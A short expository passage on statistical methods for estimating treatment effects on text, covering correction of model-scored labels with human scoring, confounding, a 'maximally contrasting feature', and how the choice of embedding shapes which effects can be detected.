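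Human scoring is expensive, so people can score a random subset of the texts and use it to correct the model's scores. Suppose that, by the model's scores, the share of texts about cars is 30 percentage points higher in the treated group than in the control group, but those scores overstate the share by 20 points in the treated group and by 5 points in the control group. The corrected effect is 30 − (20 − 5) = 15 points.

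The abstracts illustrate the statistics but not a causal effect. The team member presumably read the abstracts before sorting them, so the text influenced the label instead of the other way round. In a randomized trial, the same procedure would measure the treatment's effect.

Wibisono and Wang extend the search for outcomes to studies without randomization. They adjust for confounders and look for the score g, between 0 and 1, that maximizes θ(g). They call this score the *maximally contrasting feature*. Measuring the size of that contrast also requires new data.

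The choice of embedding limits which effects the search can find. An embedding designed to capture style might show that the AI tool makes notes more formal, but could miss that doctors had started asking patients different questions. A general-purpose embedding could pick up both, but it would also reflect differences in the patients' illnesses, which the researcher would have to adjust for.
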